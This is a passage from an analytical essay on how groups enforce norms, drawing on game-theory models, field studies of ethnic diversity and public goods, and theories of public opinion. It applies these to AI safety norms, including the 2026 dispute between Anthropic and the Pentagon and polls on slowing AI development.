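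In a large group, third parties must punish too, so they need to know who misbehaved. In a group of N, a player who meets one partner per period and never talks to anyone would need about N periods to find out about everyone, and by then the penalty is too far off to matter. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved in 2020 that cooperation breaks down under these conditions when (1−δ)√N is large, where δ is the players' discount factor. According to Wolitzky's survey, they later sharpened this to (1−δ)N. The same quantity determines whether pairs can sustain cooperation without third parties, so recognising people adds little unless they also talk.

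Cooperation is much easier to sustain if players do talk. Each player keeps a blacklist of those who have cheated a cooperator, and partners swap lists before they play. They then cooperate with anyone not on their list and cheat anyone on it. The news spreads much as the contagion did, but it punishes only the cheat, who cannot stop it by keeping quiet. Cooperation again requires only that (1−δ) log N be small. With δ at 0.99 and a million players, this is about 0.14, whereas (1−δ)N is 10,000.

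Players should blacklist only those who cheated while their partner was cooperating, so that a player who punishes a cheat doesn't end up on a list himself. They also need to be able to pass on a great many names, because most of the advantage disappears if they can send only a few different messages. The model's bad members may lie when it suits them, but Sugaya and Wolitzky admit that their results would be harder to prove if those members used their messages to do as much harm as possible, for instance by accusing honest people.

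Cheats can also change their names. Wolitzky discusses this problem for online markets, where someone with a bad rating can leave and return as a new user. If established members fully trusted newcomers, a bad rating would not deter cheating, so they have to treat newcomers less well at first. The group therefore loses some cooperation with honest newcomers. Friedman and Resnick showed that when players sometimes make mistakes and can easily change names, this limits what the group can achieve even if its members are extremely patient.

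Kandori had already shown, in his second main result, that good records let a group achieve any outcome that benefits all its members. Each member carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, that changes systematically with his conduct. The group needs an information intermediary, such as the diamond club, to keep the labels accurate.

### Punishing everyone for one breach

Outsiders who cannot tell which company is at fault may blame the whole industry. For example, a government might threaten all AI companies with heavy regulation if their total accidents exceed some threshold. In a large industry, this threat gives each company almost no reason to be careful, because its own conduct is unlikely to decide whether the threshold is reached.

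Suppose even a careful company has a 10% chance of an accident in each period, independently of the others. The government punishes every company if the total number of accidents reaches a threshold. The table shows how often it would punish an industry in which every company was careful, and how often one company's accident would decide whether the industry was punished if the others were careful. The thresholds are chosen to keep the first figure roughly the same across industry sizes.

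| Companies | Accidents that trigger punishment | Chance of punishing a careful industry | Chance that one company's accident decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 8% | 29% |
| 100 | 15 | 7% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 114 | 8% | 1.6% |

A heavier penalty could make up for the smaller influence, but it would also make every unjust punishment do more harm. The government could avoid most unjust punishments by setting a higher threshold, but that would further reduce each company's influence. If it waits for 20 accidents among 100 companies, it punishes a careful industry only 0.2% of the time, but a single company's accident also decides the outcome only about 0.2% of the time.

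Wolitzky reports a general result: when rewards and punishments apply to all members alike and each member's conduct is observed with some random error, 1−δ must shrink almost exponentially as N grows. He calls the patience this requires extremely high and probably implausible. Contagion is also a collective punishment, and it avoids this problem only because its simplest version assumes no errors, so any cheating that members see is deliberate.

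Individual punishment scales much better to large groups. If an inspector checks K of N members at random, each member's incentive to comply is proportional to K/N, so ten times as many companies need about ten times as many inspections. That may be expensive, but it is possible.

### Traders on a circle

So far every player has been equally likely to meet every other. Real groups have neighbours and strangers, and news usually travels better among neighbours. Dixit (2003), in *Trade Expansion and Contract Enforcement*, places traders around a circle on which distance can be geographic, economic or social. L, which stood for the victim's loss, now stands for half the circle's length, the distance between traders on opposite sides. Each trader trades twice, with a random partner each time. If he cheats the first partner, the second may have heard about it and offer him worse terms.

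Dixit (2007), in *Economic Governance 2*, a set of lecture notes, explains the model with three rates:

- α is the rate at which the chance of a meeting falls with distance;
- θ is the rate at which the gain from honest trade rises with distance, since faraway partners have more unusual goods or skills to offer;
- β is the rate at which the chance of hearing about a cheat falls with distance.

Traders are honest with partners up to some distance X and cheat those who are further away. The value of this honesty, V, comes from multiplying the chance of meeting a partner at each distance by the gain from trading honestly with him, and adding up the results from 0 to X. A meeting at distance x has a chance proportional to e^(−αx) and brings a gain of e^(θx), so an honest trade with an immediate neighbour is worth 1. If α is greater than θ, the sum is:

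**V(X, L) = [α/(α−θ)] × (1 − e^(−(α−θ)X)) / (1 − e^(−αL))**

With α = 2 and θ = 1, V(1,1) is about 1.46 in a small world (L = 1) where everyone is honest. In a larger world (L = 3) where everyone is also honest, V(3,3) is about 1.91, because traders also profit from distant partners. But if honesty in the larger world still reaches only as far as X = 1, V(1,3) is about 1.27, less than in the small world, because traders waste some of their meetings on people they cannot trust.

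The value X = 1 is only an illustration. In the full model, X depends on how fast news fades and how tempting it is to cheat. Everyone is honest up to a critical size, and Dixit explains why honesty is likely to shrink once the circle grows past it. At the critical size, a trader's most distant possible partner lives directly opposite him. In a larger circle, two people live at that distance, one on his left and one on his right, with newcomers between them. If he cheats the one on the left, the one on the right may never hear of it, so cheating is safer than before. Cheating also puts his future dealings with the newcomers at risk, which discourages it. In Dixit's numerical calculations, the first effect is stronger for plausible values. If news fades fast enough, honest trade eventually stops altogether.

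If an outside authority can make everyone honest at a cost of c per trader, the payoff is V(L, L) − c. The next table uses c = 0.5 and again assumes that, without the authority, honesty extends only to X = 1.

| Half-length L | Traders police themselves | Outside enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | **1.46** | 0.96 |
| 2 | **1.29** | 1.26 |
| 3 | 1.27 | **1.41** |

The authority lowers the payoff in the small world and raises it in the large one. The middle-sized world gets at most 1.29, because it is too big for its members to trust everyone they meet, but its distant trades are not valuable enough to cover the cost of enforcement. Even a very large world may not match the small one's payoff of 1.46, a result Dixit jokingly calls an "anti-globalization theorem". With these values of α and θ, V(L, L) never rises above 2, so no amount of growth is enough if c is more than about 0.54.

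Dixit acknowledges that his model compares worlds of different sizes but does not follow one world as it grows. It therefore cannot show when members would agree to pay for an authority, or whether they would stay stuck with an arrangement that no longer worked. *Elite-Led and Majoritarian Institutional Reforms* similarly notes that economists understand the benefits of moving to formal law better than they understand how the move happens.

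*Social Distance and Self-Enforcing Exchange* argues that people can reduce the social distance between them by sending signals before they trade, and that this can sustain honest trade among large numbers of very different people. If so, the critical size depends partly on what strangers are willing to do to win trust.

Outside enforcement can also weaken informal enforcement. Masten and Prufer (2014) find that courts and communities tend to support different kinds of transactions, but that courts make community enforcement less effective. Dixit's notes give one reason. If two partners can fall back on a court-enforced contract, a cheat loses less when the relationship breaks down. With G = 1 and certain punishment, the compliance condition requires δ to be at least 0.5. If the courts guarantee the cheat half of the cooperative payoff from then on, δ must be at least 0.67. A regulator that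 can enforce only part of a safety norm could similarly reduce what a developer stands to lose by breaking the rest.

### Which group does an AI norm have to bind?

Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so their number alone should not prevent them from policing one another, since N and log N are both small. They know one another by name, so they can single out an offender, and even collective blame gives each of them some reason to be careful, as the row for five companies suggests. They also compete with all their rivals at once rather than one at a time, which brings them close to the case where everyone sees everything and size hardly matters. But they see only part of what their rivals do, and a developer may learn of a new model within minutes of its release yet never find out which tests the rival skipped.

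Even a small group may include a company that will not cooperate on any terms. If each of six developers had an independent 10% chance of refusing, there would be a 47% chance that at least one would. The others could identify it and refuse to deal with it, but they might still feel they had to keep up with it. In the random-matching models, a player who meets a cheat loses one round and then moves on to someone else, whereas developers cannot move on from a rival that takes their customers.

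Deployers are far more numerous, and they differ in size, trade, language and country, so they seem closer to Dixit's traders. A developer probably knows its largest business customers well and hears quickly if one misuses the model, but it may know little about a small firm abroad that bought access through a reseller. Most deployers have names and contracts, so a developer could in principle refuse to serve one that had broken the rules elsewhere. To do that, it would need to hear about the breach and be sure the firm had not come back under another name.

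People who alter open-weight models come closest to the conditions in which Sugaya and Wolitzky find that cooperation fails. There may be very many of them, they can work anonymously, and nobody knows how many would ignore a safety norm whatever others did. Enforcement is probably even harder here than in their theoretical model, where a cheat suffers when other players stop cooperating because he has to keep dealing with them. Someone who has downloaded an AI model and removed its safeguards can keep using it on his own computer without anybody's cooperation.

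## What happens to enforcement when a community is divided?

Members of a community can differ in their interests, their values and whom they know, and each difference affects enforcement. In a village whose public well needs a new pump, for example, households with their own wells would gain little from the repair. Some villagers may believe that water should be free, while others think that whoever drinks should pay. The village may also consist of two groups of families that rarely visit each other or intermarry.

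Each difference can stop enforcement at a different step. A household that gains little from the pump has little reason to press its neighbours to pay. One that thinks water should be free doesn't see a refusal to pay as a breach. A family on the far side of the village may never hear who refused, or may not do him any favours that it could withdraw. Ethnic groups often differ in all three ways, so when a mixed community cooperates less than a uniform one, it is hard to tell which difference is the cause.

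### Schools and wells in western Kenya

*Ethnic Diversity, Social Sanctions, and Public Goods in Kenya* (Miguel and Gugerty, 2004) compared 84 primary schools in Busia and Teso, two farming districts where most people are Luhya or Teso. The government paid the teachers, but parents had to raise the money for books, chalk, desks and classrooms through school fees and harambees. A harambee is a public fundraiser where people come forward one at a time to pay while the crowd cheers.

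Parents could easily free ride, because a presidential decree stopped schools from permanently expelling children over unpaid fees. Schools pressured parents instead. Ten of the twelve headmasters whom Miguel and Gugerty interviewed regularly read out the names of late payers at meetings. One headmaster said that parents who had paid "become very bitter, and help us collect money from others".

Miguel and Gugerty measured diversity as the chance that two people picked at random belong to different ethnic groups. A school that is 89% Luhya and 11% Teso scores about 0.20, which was the average. Compared with complete uniformity, average diversity was associated with schools raising 29 shillings less per pupil locally, or about 20% of the typical amount. That is roughly the price of one textbook for every five pupils.

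Nearly all of the shortfall came from harambees, public fundraisers where everyone can see who gives. Weaker pressure on parents may explain this. In areas of average diversity, school committee minutes recorded 31% fewer threats and other forms of pressure against parents than in uniform areas. They recorded just as much routine business, so poor record-keeping probably doesn't explain the difference.

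Mixed areas may differ from others in some way besides their ethnic mix. Miguel and Gugerty point out that the pattern of settlement dates from the nineteenth century and has changed little since. Of 507 local households in another survey, only three had bought or sold land in 1997 or 1998. Parents in mixed areas had about as much education as parents elsewhere. Their children also owned about as many textbooks, which suggests that the parents did not care less about schooling. When 2,251 parents gave their main reason for choosing a school, fewer than 1% gave an answer that could mean they wanted to be with their own ethnic group.

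Miguel and Gugerty explain the shortfall with a model in which people can punish only members of their own group. Suppose that paying costs a household 0.6, and that every household's benefit equals the share of the village that pays. No household would pay voluntarily, because one payment barely changes that share. But a group can make all its members pay, and the model assumes that it does so when they gain at least as much as they spend. A group that makes up a share n of the village adds n to everyone's benefit, so it pays only if n is at least 0.6.

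| Village | Who pays | Result for the larger group | Result for the smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group | Everyone | 0.4 | – |
| 80% and 20% | The larger group | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 55% and 45% | Nobody | 0 | 0 |

Households in all three villages want the same thing and value it equally. The last village gets nothing only because neither group's sanctions reach far enough. Wolitzky objects that the model assumes sanctions stop at the group's edge instead of explaining why they do.

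The records also fit other explanations. A committee that didn't plan a large fundraiser had less need to threaten anyone, and weak support for a school could have reduced both funding and threats. The minutes usually don't identify the parents under pressure, so Miguel and Gugerty could not check whether minorities free ride more, as the model predicts for a village split 80 to 20.

The results for 667 village wells are weaker. A well in an area of average diversity was 6 percentage points less likely to work properly than one in a uniform area, but the difference was not quite statistically significant after adjusting for similarities between nearby places. The data also didn't cover when each well was built or sanctions against people who didn't pay for repairs. Interviews with 33 water committees also showed a difference in values, as many residents thought the water should be free to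 everyone.

### Affection or fear of disapproval?

People might give more to a shared project that benefits their own group because they like that group better. In *Why Does Ethnic Diversity Undermine Public Goods Provision?*, Habyarimana, Humphreys and colleagues (2007) tested this and several other explanations separately. They recruited 300 randomly chosen residents of a poor, ethnically mixed part of Kampala, Uganda, where services such as security and rubbish collection depended largely on what neighbours were willing to contribute.

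When the researchers first asked residents what they wanted, members of different ethnic groups gave similar answers about whether security, drainage or rubbish collection mattered most, and about how to provide them. But the researchers had chosen these subjects because residents cared about them, and other subjects might have divided the groups more.

Next, each participant received 1,000 shillings in coins, about a day's income, to divide between himself and two strangers whose photographs he could see on a screen. When the strangers could not see him, he gave no more to members of his own ethnic group than to others. In a separate game with two large coins, the most selfish 40% of participants had always kept one for themselves. When the giver's photograph was on everyone's screen, these participants gave members of their own group between 23 and 52 shillings more than they gave outsiders.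 The less selfish participants still did not favour their own group.

Habyarimana and colleagues think the selfish players favoured their own group because they feared its disapproval. Affection would have led them to do the same when nobody could see them, and they did not. Nobody could punish anyone in this game, so the researchers are assuming that people behave in a laboratory as they do in a neighbourhood, where others can punish them. They accept that other explanations are possible. For instance, people may just expect their own group to cooperate, and so cooperate too.

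Results from a prisoner's dilemma game partly support their reading. Players were 18 percentage points more likely to cooperate with a member of their own group than with an outsider. The researchers then added an enforcer, who watched both players and could pay 500 shillings to wipe out a player's earnings for the round. Cooperation rose from 56% to 62% overall, and players no longer cooperated more with their own group than with outsiders. Players who cannot count on their own group's norms may still respond to a third party who can punish them.

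However, the enforcers were not impartial. Less selfish enforcers punished cheats 58% of the time when all three people came from the same group, but only 35% of the time otherwise. Enforcers overall also punished about one in six cooperating players.

To test whether people can find members of their own group more easily, Habyarimana and colleagues sent 148 participants to each look for a stranger in a named parish. Each had the stranger's name and photograph, and could earn 20,000 shillings by finding him within three hours. They found 43% of the strangers from their own ethnic group and 28% of the others. With so few searches, the difference could partly be luck, but it suggests that someone who cheats a person from another group is harder to trace. Group membership made less difference to how well people worked together. Pairs from the same group solved a jigsaw puzzle 48% of the time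 and mixed pairs 38%, a difference too small to rule out chance.

### Disagreement about whom to punish, and how

Enforcers in Kampala punished cheats about twice as often as cooperators, but this pattern does not hold everywhere. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran public goods games with punishment in 16 places around the world. In some places people punished only those who contributed little, but in others they punished high contributors just as much, a practice researchers call antisocial punishment. According to *Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment*, it was common among students in Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens, whereas groups in Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich soon learned to invest together for mutual benefit.

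Punishment deters free riding only if free riders lose more by it than contributors do. In Fehr and Gächter's game, a penalty of 12 units cancelled a free rider's gain. But if the others would also have taken 12 units from him for contributing, free riding still left him 12 units better off. Herrmann and colleagues found that in some places, antisocial punishment of contributors was strong enough to cancel the benefit of allowing punishment.

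Antisocial punishment was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* reports that the economist Herbert Gintis also saw a link with democracy, since six of the countries with the least antisocial punishment score highly on political rights and press freedom. China also had little antisocial punishment but scores badly on both, so the link is weak at best. The sixteen places studied are too few to separate the effects of law, democracy and civic norms.

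These experiments compared societies with one another, and they show that people from the same place can fail to support a useful norm. They did not put people from different societies in the same group, but if a student from Zurich played with one from Muscat, each might well misread the other's penalties.

People also differ on which penalties are acceptable. Eriksson and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, found that in societies where people rate physical confrontation and ostracism as less appropriate, they tend to rate gossip as more appropriate. Members of a community can therefore agree that someone has done wrong but disagree about the penalty. If half of them think shunning is fair and the rest think it is cruel, those who shun an offender may face punishment themselves.

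### Groups that police their own members

Members of a divided community can sometimes leave punishment to the offender's own group. In *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (1996), the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin argued that ethnic groups live in peace far more often than they fight, and that two kinds of expectation can sustain this. People may avoid starting disputes because they fear that any dispute between two individuals will quickly draw in both groups. Or a victim may let an offence pass because he expects the offender's group to find and punish its own member. Fearon and Laitin called this in-group policing. Miguel and Gugerty acknowledge that both mechanisms may be important, though their own model leaves them out.

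The compliance condition shows why in-group policing can work better than collective retaliation. Suppose a man does nine tenths of his business within his own group, and would gain a whole period's income by cheating an outsider, so G is 1. The outsiders know which group he belongs to but not who he is. If they stop dealing with the whole group, he and every innocent member lose a tenth of their future income. The effective chance of punishment, q, is then 0.1, so δ must be at least 0.91 to keep him honest.

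If his own group shuns him instead, he loses nine tenths of his income and innocent people lose nothing. Even with only an 80% chance that the group identifies him and acts, q is 0.72 and δ need only be about 0.58. Because people keep mostly to their own group, insiders can punish them more easily than outsiders can.

A group can police its own members only if it can identify the offender. Habyarimana and colleagues note that, on Fearon and Laitin's account, members of an ethnic group may meet more often and find it easier to judge one another's character. The offender must also depend on the group. A man like Frank Ellis, the Shasta County rancher who did not care what his neighbours or fellow ranchers thought, would be as hard for his own group to police as for outsiders.

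The group also needs a reason to punish a member who harms an outsider, and fear of retaliation can provide one. If the group in the example has 100 members and the outsiders stop dealing with all of them, the group loses the equivalent of ten people's entire income each period. Each member may still prefer to let somebody else confront the offender, so the threat does not remove second-order free riding.

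Finally, the victim's group must not retaliate, and must trust that the other group will punish the offender, even though it may never see the punishment. The two groups must agree fairly closely on which acts against outsiders are wrong, even if their values otherwise differ. If the offender's group thinks a deal was sharp but fair and the victim's group thinks it was theft, the offender's group will not punish anyone, and the victim's group may conclude that everyone in the other group approves of stealing.

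### Strangers who earn trust

In *Social Distance and Self-Enforcing Exchange*, the economist Peter Leeson (2008) argues that individual outsiders can also show a group they are trustworthy by adopting its customs or religion before trading with it. Demanding practices are more convincing because they are not worth the trouble to someone who plans to cheat once and leave.

For example, suppose honest trade is worth 1 per period and a cheat can take 2 before the group throws him out. With δ at 0.9, a trader who plans to stay expects honest trade to be worth 10 in total. If learning the group's language and following its religious rules takes effort equivalent to 5, he still gains 5, while the cheat would lose 3. The group can therefore trust those who have made the effort, even though it knows nothing else about them.

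Becoming like the members must cost a newcomer more than a cheat could take but less than an honest trader expects to earn. If a cheat could take 12, no cost would work, because any cost high enough to keep him out would also keep out the honest trader. The method is also easier for a merchant with years of business ahead than for someone who needs to buy only once. Vouching, which the New York Diamond Dealers Club required for visiting dealers, is an alternative that doesn't require newcomers to become like the members.

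### Which divisions matter most?

Differing interests can weaken cooperation, but a strong common need can outweigh other divisions. Miguel and Gugerty cite research by Asim Khwaja in northern Pakistan, where socially mixed communities maintained shared projects less well because the benefits were divided less equally. They also cite Robert Wade's work in India, where socially diverse farming villages were more likely to organise effectively when a lack of irrigation put their crops at greater risk.

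In a 2004 paper on communities that manage forests, Amy Poteete and Elinor Ostrom likewise found that differences among members do not have a uniform effect and that a group's rules can help it overcome them. This fits the design principles in Ostrom's earlier work, several of which give people with different stakes a reason to keep the same rule.

Ethnic difference alone does not reliably weaken cooperation. *Collective Action in Diverse Sierra Leone Communities*, by Glennerster, Miguel and Rothenberg, found that after the country's civil war, more diverse places did not provide worse public goods. The researchers used ethnic data from the 1963 census because people may have since chosen where to live. Edward Miguel also worked on the Kenyan research, so the different results do not come from opposing groups of researchers.

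Government policy may be part of the explanation. Miguel's *Tribe or Nation?* compares a rural district in western Kenya with a nearby one in western Tanzania that had similar geography and colonial history. Tanzania's governments had worked harder to build a common national identity, for instance through language and education, and mixed communities provided public goods considerably better in the Tanzanian district than in the Kenyan one. A comparison of only two districts can't rule out other causes, but it suggests that people can learn to treat members of other groups as neighbours they must answer to.

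That possibility affects what a divided community should do. It could separate its groups, much as a large community can split up to limit the harm from members who never cooperate, but Miguel and Gugerty warn that promoting ethnic separation would probably do serious social and political harm in the long run. Habyarimana and colleagues recommend more repeated contact between groups and a freer flow of information, so that people can learn the reputations of those in other ethnic groups.

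When people who want much the same things cooperate day to day, the division that seems to matter most is between those who know and answer to one another and those who do not. The evidence is reasonably good but indirect. The Kenyan committee minutes record threats but not their effects, and fear of punishment in the Kampala experiments is inferred from how people behave when others can see them. Both sources come from a single region of East Africa.

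Differences in values are harder to rank because neither team studied people who disagreed deeply about right and wrong. Antisocial punishment, in which people punish those who keep the norm, suggests that some disagreements could be worse than a lack of ties. An offender whom others don't know may go unpunished, but this takes nothing extra from those who comply, whereas antisocial punishment makes compliance itself less attractive. Suppose G is 1, every breach is punished, and hostile neighbours take away a quarter of what a member gains by complying. He then needs a δ of at least 0.63 to keep the norm, compared with 0.5 if they left him alone. More contact between groups would not solve this and could make it worse by showing the hostile neighbours whom to punish.

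## What happens when publics are large, organised and opposed?

People in a divided village can at least find out who their neighbours are, but most people with an opinion about an AI model will never meet the others who share it or anyone from the company that made it. Together they form a public, a set of people who are affected by the same matter, pay attention to it and form opinions on it. A public can be far larger than a community, and a single act by a company can create several publics that want opposite things.

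### Can a public punish anyone?

The American sociologist Edward Ross examined public opinion as a form of punishment in *Social Control* (1901). A later work, also titled *Social Control*, explains that he began with the move from farming communities, where people dealt with one another face to face, to crowded industrial cities. Sympathy and a shared sense of justice had held the communities together, but the cities had to build and maintain their controls deliberately.

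Ross thought public opinion takes few resources, acts quickly, adapts to circumstances and reaches conduct that the law leaves alone. He compared the law to a blade that moves up and down in its groove, and public censure to a flexible lash. But opinion is vague about what it forbids, and the public soon loses interest.

A few years later, Ross was more worried that public opinion had not kept up with new kinds of wrongdoing. In *Sin and Society* (1907), he likened the public's reactions to "gongs and stink-pots in a modern battle". People reserved their anger for the thief they could picture, while a respectable director could injure thousands of strangers from his office. A manager who cuts short a safety test is a wrongdoer of this newer kind.

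In *The phantom public*, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1925) doubted that better-informed opinion was possible and compared the private citizen to "a deaf spectator in the back row". Nobody has time to study every public question, and adding up the opinions of millions of people who have not studied a question does not produce knowledge. Lippmann therefore wanted the public to leave the substance of a dispute to those directly involved, and to step in only when they fail to settle it, by backing one side. The public would choose a side by outward signs, such as whether a party keeps to a settled rule and whether it will submit to an inquiry.

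This suggestion is useful for AI safety norms because most customers can understand that a developer has refused to let outsiders check its tests for weapons knowledge, even though few can judge whether the tests are any good. However, a company may learn to give the right signs and change little else.

The philosopher John Dewey accepted much of Lippmann's diagnosis but drew a more hopeful conclusion. He defined a public as everyone whom the indirect consequences of other people's dealings affect so seriously that someone needs to look after those consequences. In *The Public and Its Problems*, Dewey (1927) wrote, "There is too much public, a public too diffused and scattered." Each consequence affects its own group of people, these groups overlap, and little holds them together. A woman whose photograph Grok has altered shares an interest with thousands of others in many countries, but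 she may not know who they are, or even that the picture exists.

Dewey's remedy was freer inquiry and better communication, so that affected people could discover what they had in common. He agreed that they need experts, who know best how to fix a problem, but thought that experts also need them, because those who live with a problem know best what it is.

Better communication may still leave a public divided. Ross, in *Social Psychology*, pointed out that a society can be undecided even though its members are not. If nobody had made up their mind, there would be no conflict, and a deadlock usually means that many people have reached opposite conclusions.

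### Small groups with a lot at stake

The sociologist Herbert Blumer argued in *Public Opinion and Public Opinion Polling* (1948) that merely counting opinions misrepresents their effect, because opinion influences decisions through organised groups that differ greatly in power. A legislator hears from unions, trade associations and large employers, and weighs each by how much it can help or harm him. A poll gives the same weight to a leader with thousands of committed followers as to a recluse who will never act on his answer. Blumer granted that polls can predict elections, because every vote in them counts equally.

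*The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, explains why some groups organise and others do not. Olson argued that a member of a group will act alone for the common benefit only if his own share of it is worth more than the action costs him. As an invented example, suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $20 million each and save 100 million people $2 each. The public would gain $200 million and the companies would lose $100 million, so the rule is worth having. But if a lobbying campaign costs $5 million, any one of the companies would profit by funding a campaign against the rule on its own, while no member of the public would spend $5 million to gain $2.

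Olson argues that large groups can overcome this if they compel their members to contribute or offer them something that non-members cannot get. A union, for example, might provide insurance and use part of its members' dues to lobby. His theory is less useful for explaining why people give money to a cause because they believe in it. A few wealthy believers can also pay for a campaign on behalf of a public that would never have organised itself.

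### When one public rewards what another punishes

Once several publics have organised, they can cancel out one another's punishments. Some customers may leave over a breach while others start buying because of it. An investor or a government may also make up for the offender's losses.

The compliance condition shows how quickly this weakens a norm. In this example, a firm would gain one period's income from a breach, so G is 1. Groups that provide 40% of its future business would punish the breach by leaving. The table shows what happens if other groups reward the breach with new business, measured as a share of the future business the firm would otherwise have had. The figures are invented.

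| Business lost | New business gained | Net loss | Lowest δ at which the firm complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 40% | 0.71 |
| 40% | 20% | 20% | 0.83 |
| 40% | 35% | 5% | 0.95 |
| 40% | 45% | Gain of 5% | None is high enough |

In the third row, many people feel strongly about the breach, yet the firm loses only a twentieth of its business. Anyone who looked only at its sales might think hardly anybody had noticed. In the last row, a patient firm has even more reason to break the norm than an impatient one, because it cares more about the business it will gain.

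Something like the case in the last row happened briefly to the food company Goya. In July 2020 its chief executive, Robert Unanue, praised President Donald Trump at the White House. Trump's opponents called for a boycott, and his supporters responded with a "buycott", urging people to buy more. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu, 2023) used household purchase records to measure the effect on sales. The boycott got more attention than the buycott on social media and in the press, but Goya's sales rose by 22%. Much of the increase came from first-time buyers in strongly Republican counties. The paper found no comparable fall in strongly Democratic counties or among Latino shoppers, Goya's core customers, who may have been loyal to the brand or had no good substitute.

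The increase disappeared within three weeks, and Unanue refused to apologise. Such short-lived reactions are weak sanctions even when no other customers offset them. If 40% of a firm's customers left for three weeks and then came back, it would lose only 1.2 weeks' sales, so their threat to leave could not deter a breach worth more than that. Buying a can of beans once as a gesture is also cheap and easy, whereas a business that has built its software around one AI model cannot easily switch to another.

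### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government punished the AI developer Anthropic for keeping what the company regarded as a safety norm. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had been using Anthropic's model Claude since March 2025 under a usage policy that limited what the department could do with it. According to Anthropic's account, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department insisted in September 2025 that it be free to put Claude to any lawful use. Anthropic agreed to give up all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

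The Pentagon's own norm was that a private supplier should not decide how the armed forces use what they have bought, so each side saw the other as the offender. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) reports that on 27 February, after the talks failed, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had historically kept for foreign adversaries, and told military contractors to cut commercial ties with it.

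Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million. According to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, the company warned that the order to contractors could cost it billions. As in the Maghribi case, the penalty depended on third parties, but here the government ordered them to take part, whether or not they thought Anthropic had done anything wrong.

OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order, and some users called for a boycott of its chatbot, ChatGPT, in response. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans deleted the ChatGPT app nearly four times as often on 28 February as on the day before. Anthropic's Claude rose to the top of Apple's US download chart. Within days, OpenAI had added wording against domestic surveillance of Americans to its contract, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted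 that the company had rushed the deal.

Public pressure seems to have changed OpenAI's conduct here, though only in minor ways, since the company kept the contract. A weekend of deleted apps is also weak evidence of how much business it lost in the long run, because many of those users may not have been paying.

The courts then divided over whether the government had gone too far. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California found that it had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising its position. But according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, she wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". She also noted that shortly before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to force Anthropic to supply its technology, which made little sense if he thought it dangerous.

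A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but said the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority found that the department had reasonably feared that the company might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary. On that reading, a restriction that some customers regard as a safeguard can lead another customer to regard the product as a national security risk.

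The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but not out of the rest of the government. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

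Pressure from the Pentagon led Anthropic to drop most of its restrictions before the dispute became public. The much harsher penalties that followed did not make it drop the last two, perhaps partly because the Pentagon needed Claude and would have harmed itself by giving it up. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a March report that the military was still using the model in its bombing campaign in Iran. The Pentagon has nevertheless been removing Claude. A smaller company with fewer other customers might have given way.

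### A majority for going slower

Opinion on AI safety is much less evenly divided than opinion on Donald Trump. Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 1,277 American adults online over four days ending on 20 September 2026. According to the Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. The same share thought developing AI safely was more important than staying ahead of the rest of the world, while 23% put staying ahead first. When asked about slowing development, 55% called it a good thing, 13% called it a bad thing, and the rest were unsure or gave no answer.

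Another poll, by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, found that the parties differ but are not clearly opposed. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% of adults say AI is developing too fast, including about three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans. Only 8% of adults say it is moving too slowly. Most people in both parties want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

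Employees of AI companies also supported a slower pace, in a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, and the heads of leading developers asked for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Employees have some advantages over the general public because they are few, see what outsiders cannot, and are hard to replace. In September, an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned because he feared that AI could wipe out humanity.

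Trump still rejected a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage, and relied instead on a voluntary accord with some of the companies. The poll results did not change his policy either, although 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI.

Blumer's objection helps explain why such a large majority had so little effect. It takes no effort to tell a pollster that a slowdown would be a good thing, and many who said so probably kept using the same products. If everyone in the Reuters/Ipsos poll were a customer and acted on their answer, a developer that refused to slow down would lose 55% of its business and gain 13%. With G at 1, that would deter any firm with a δ above about 0.70.

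They may also disagree about what should happen next. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters favoured careful development over racing ahead, but *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports little agreement on who should regulate AI. Trust in companies to regulate themselves is low. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% the year before.

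### Money on both sides

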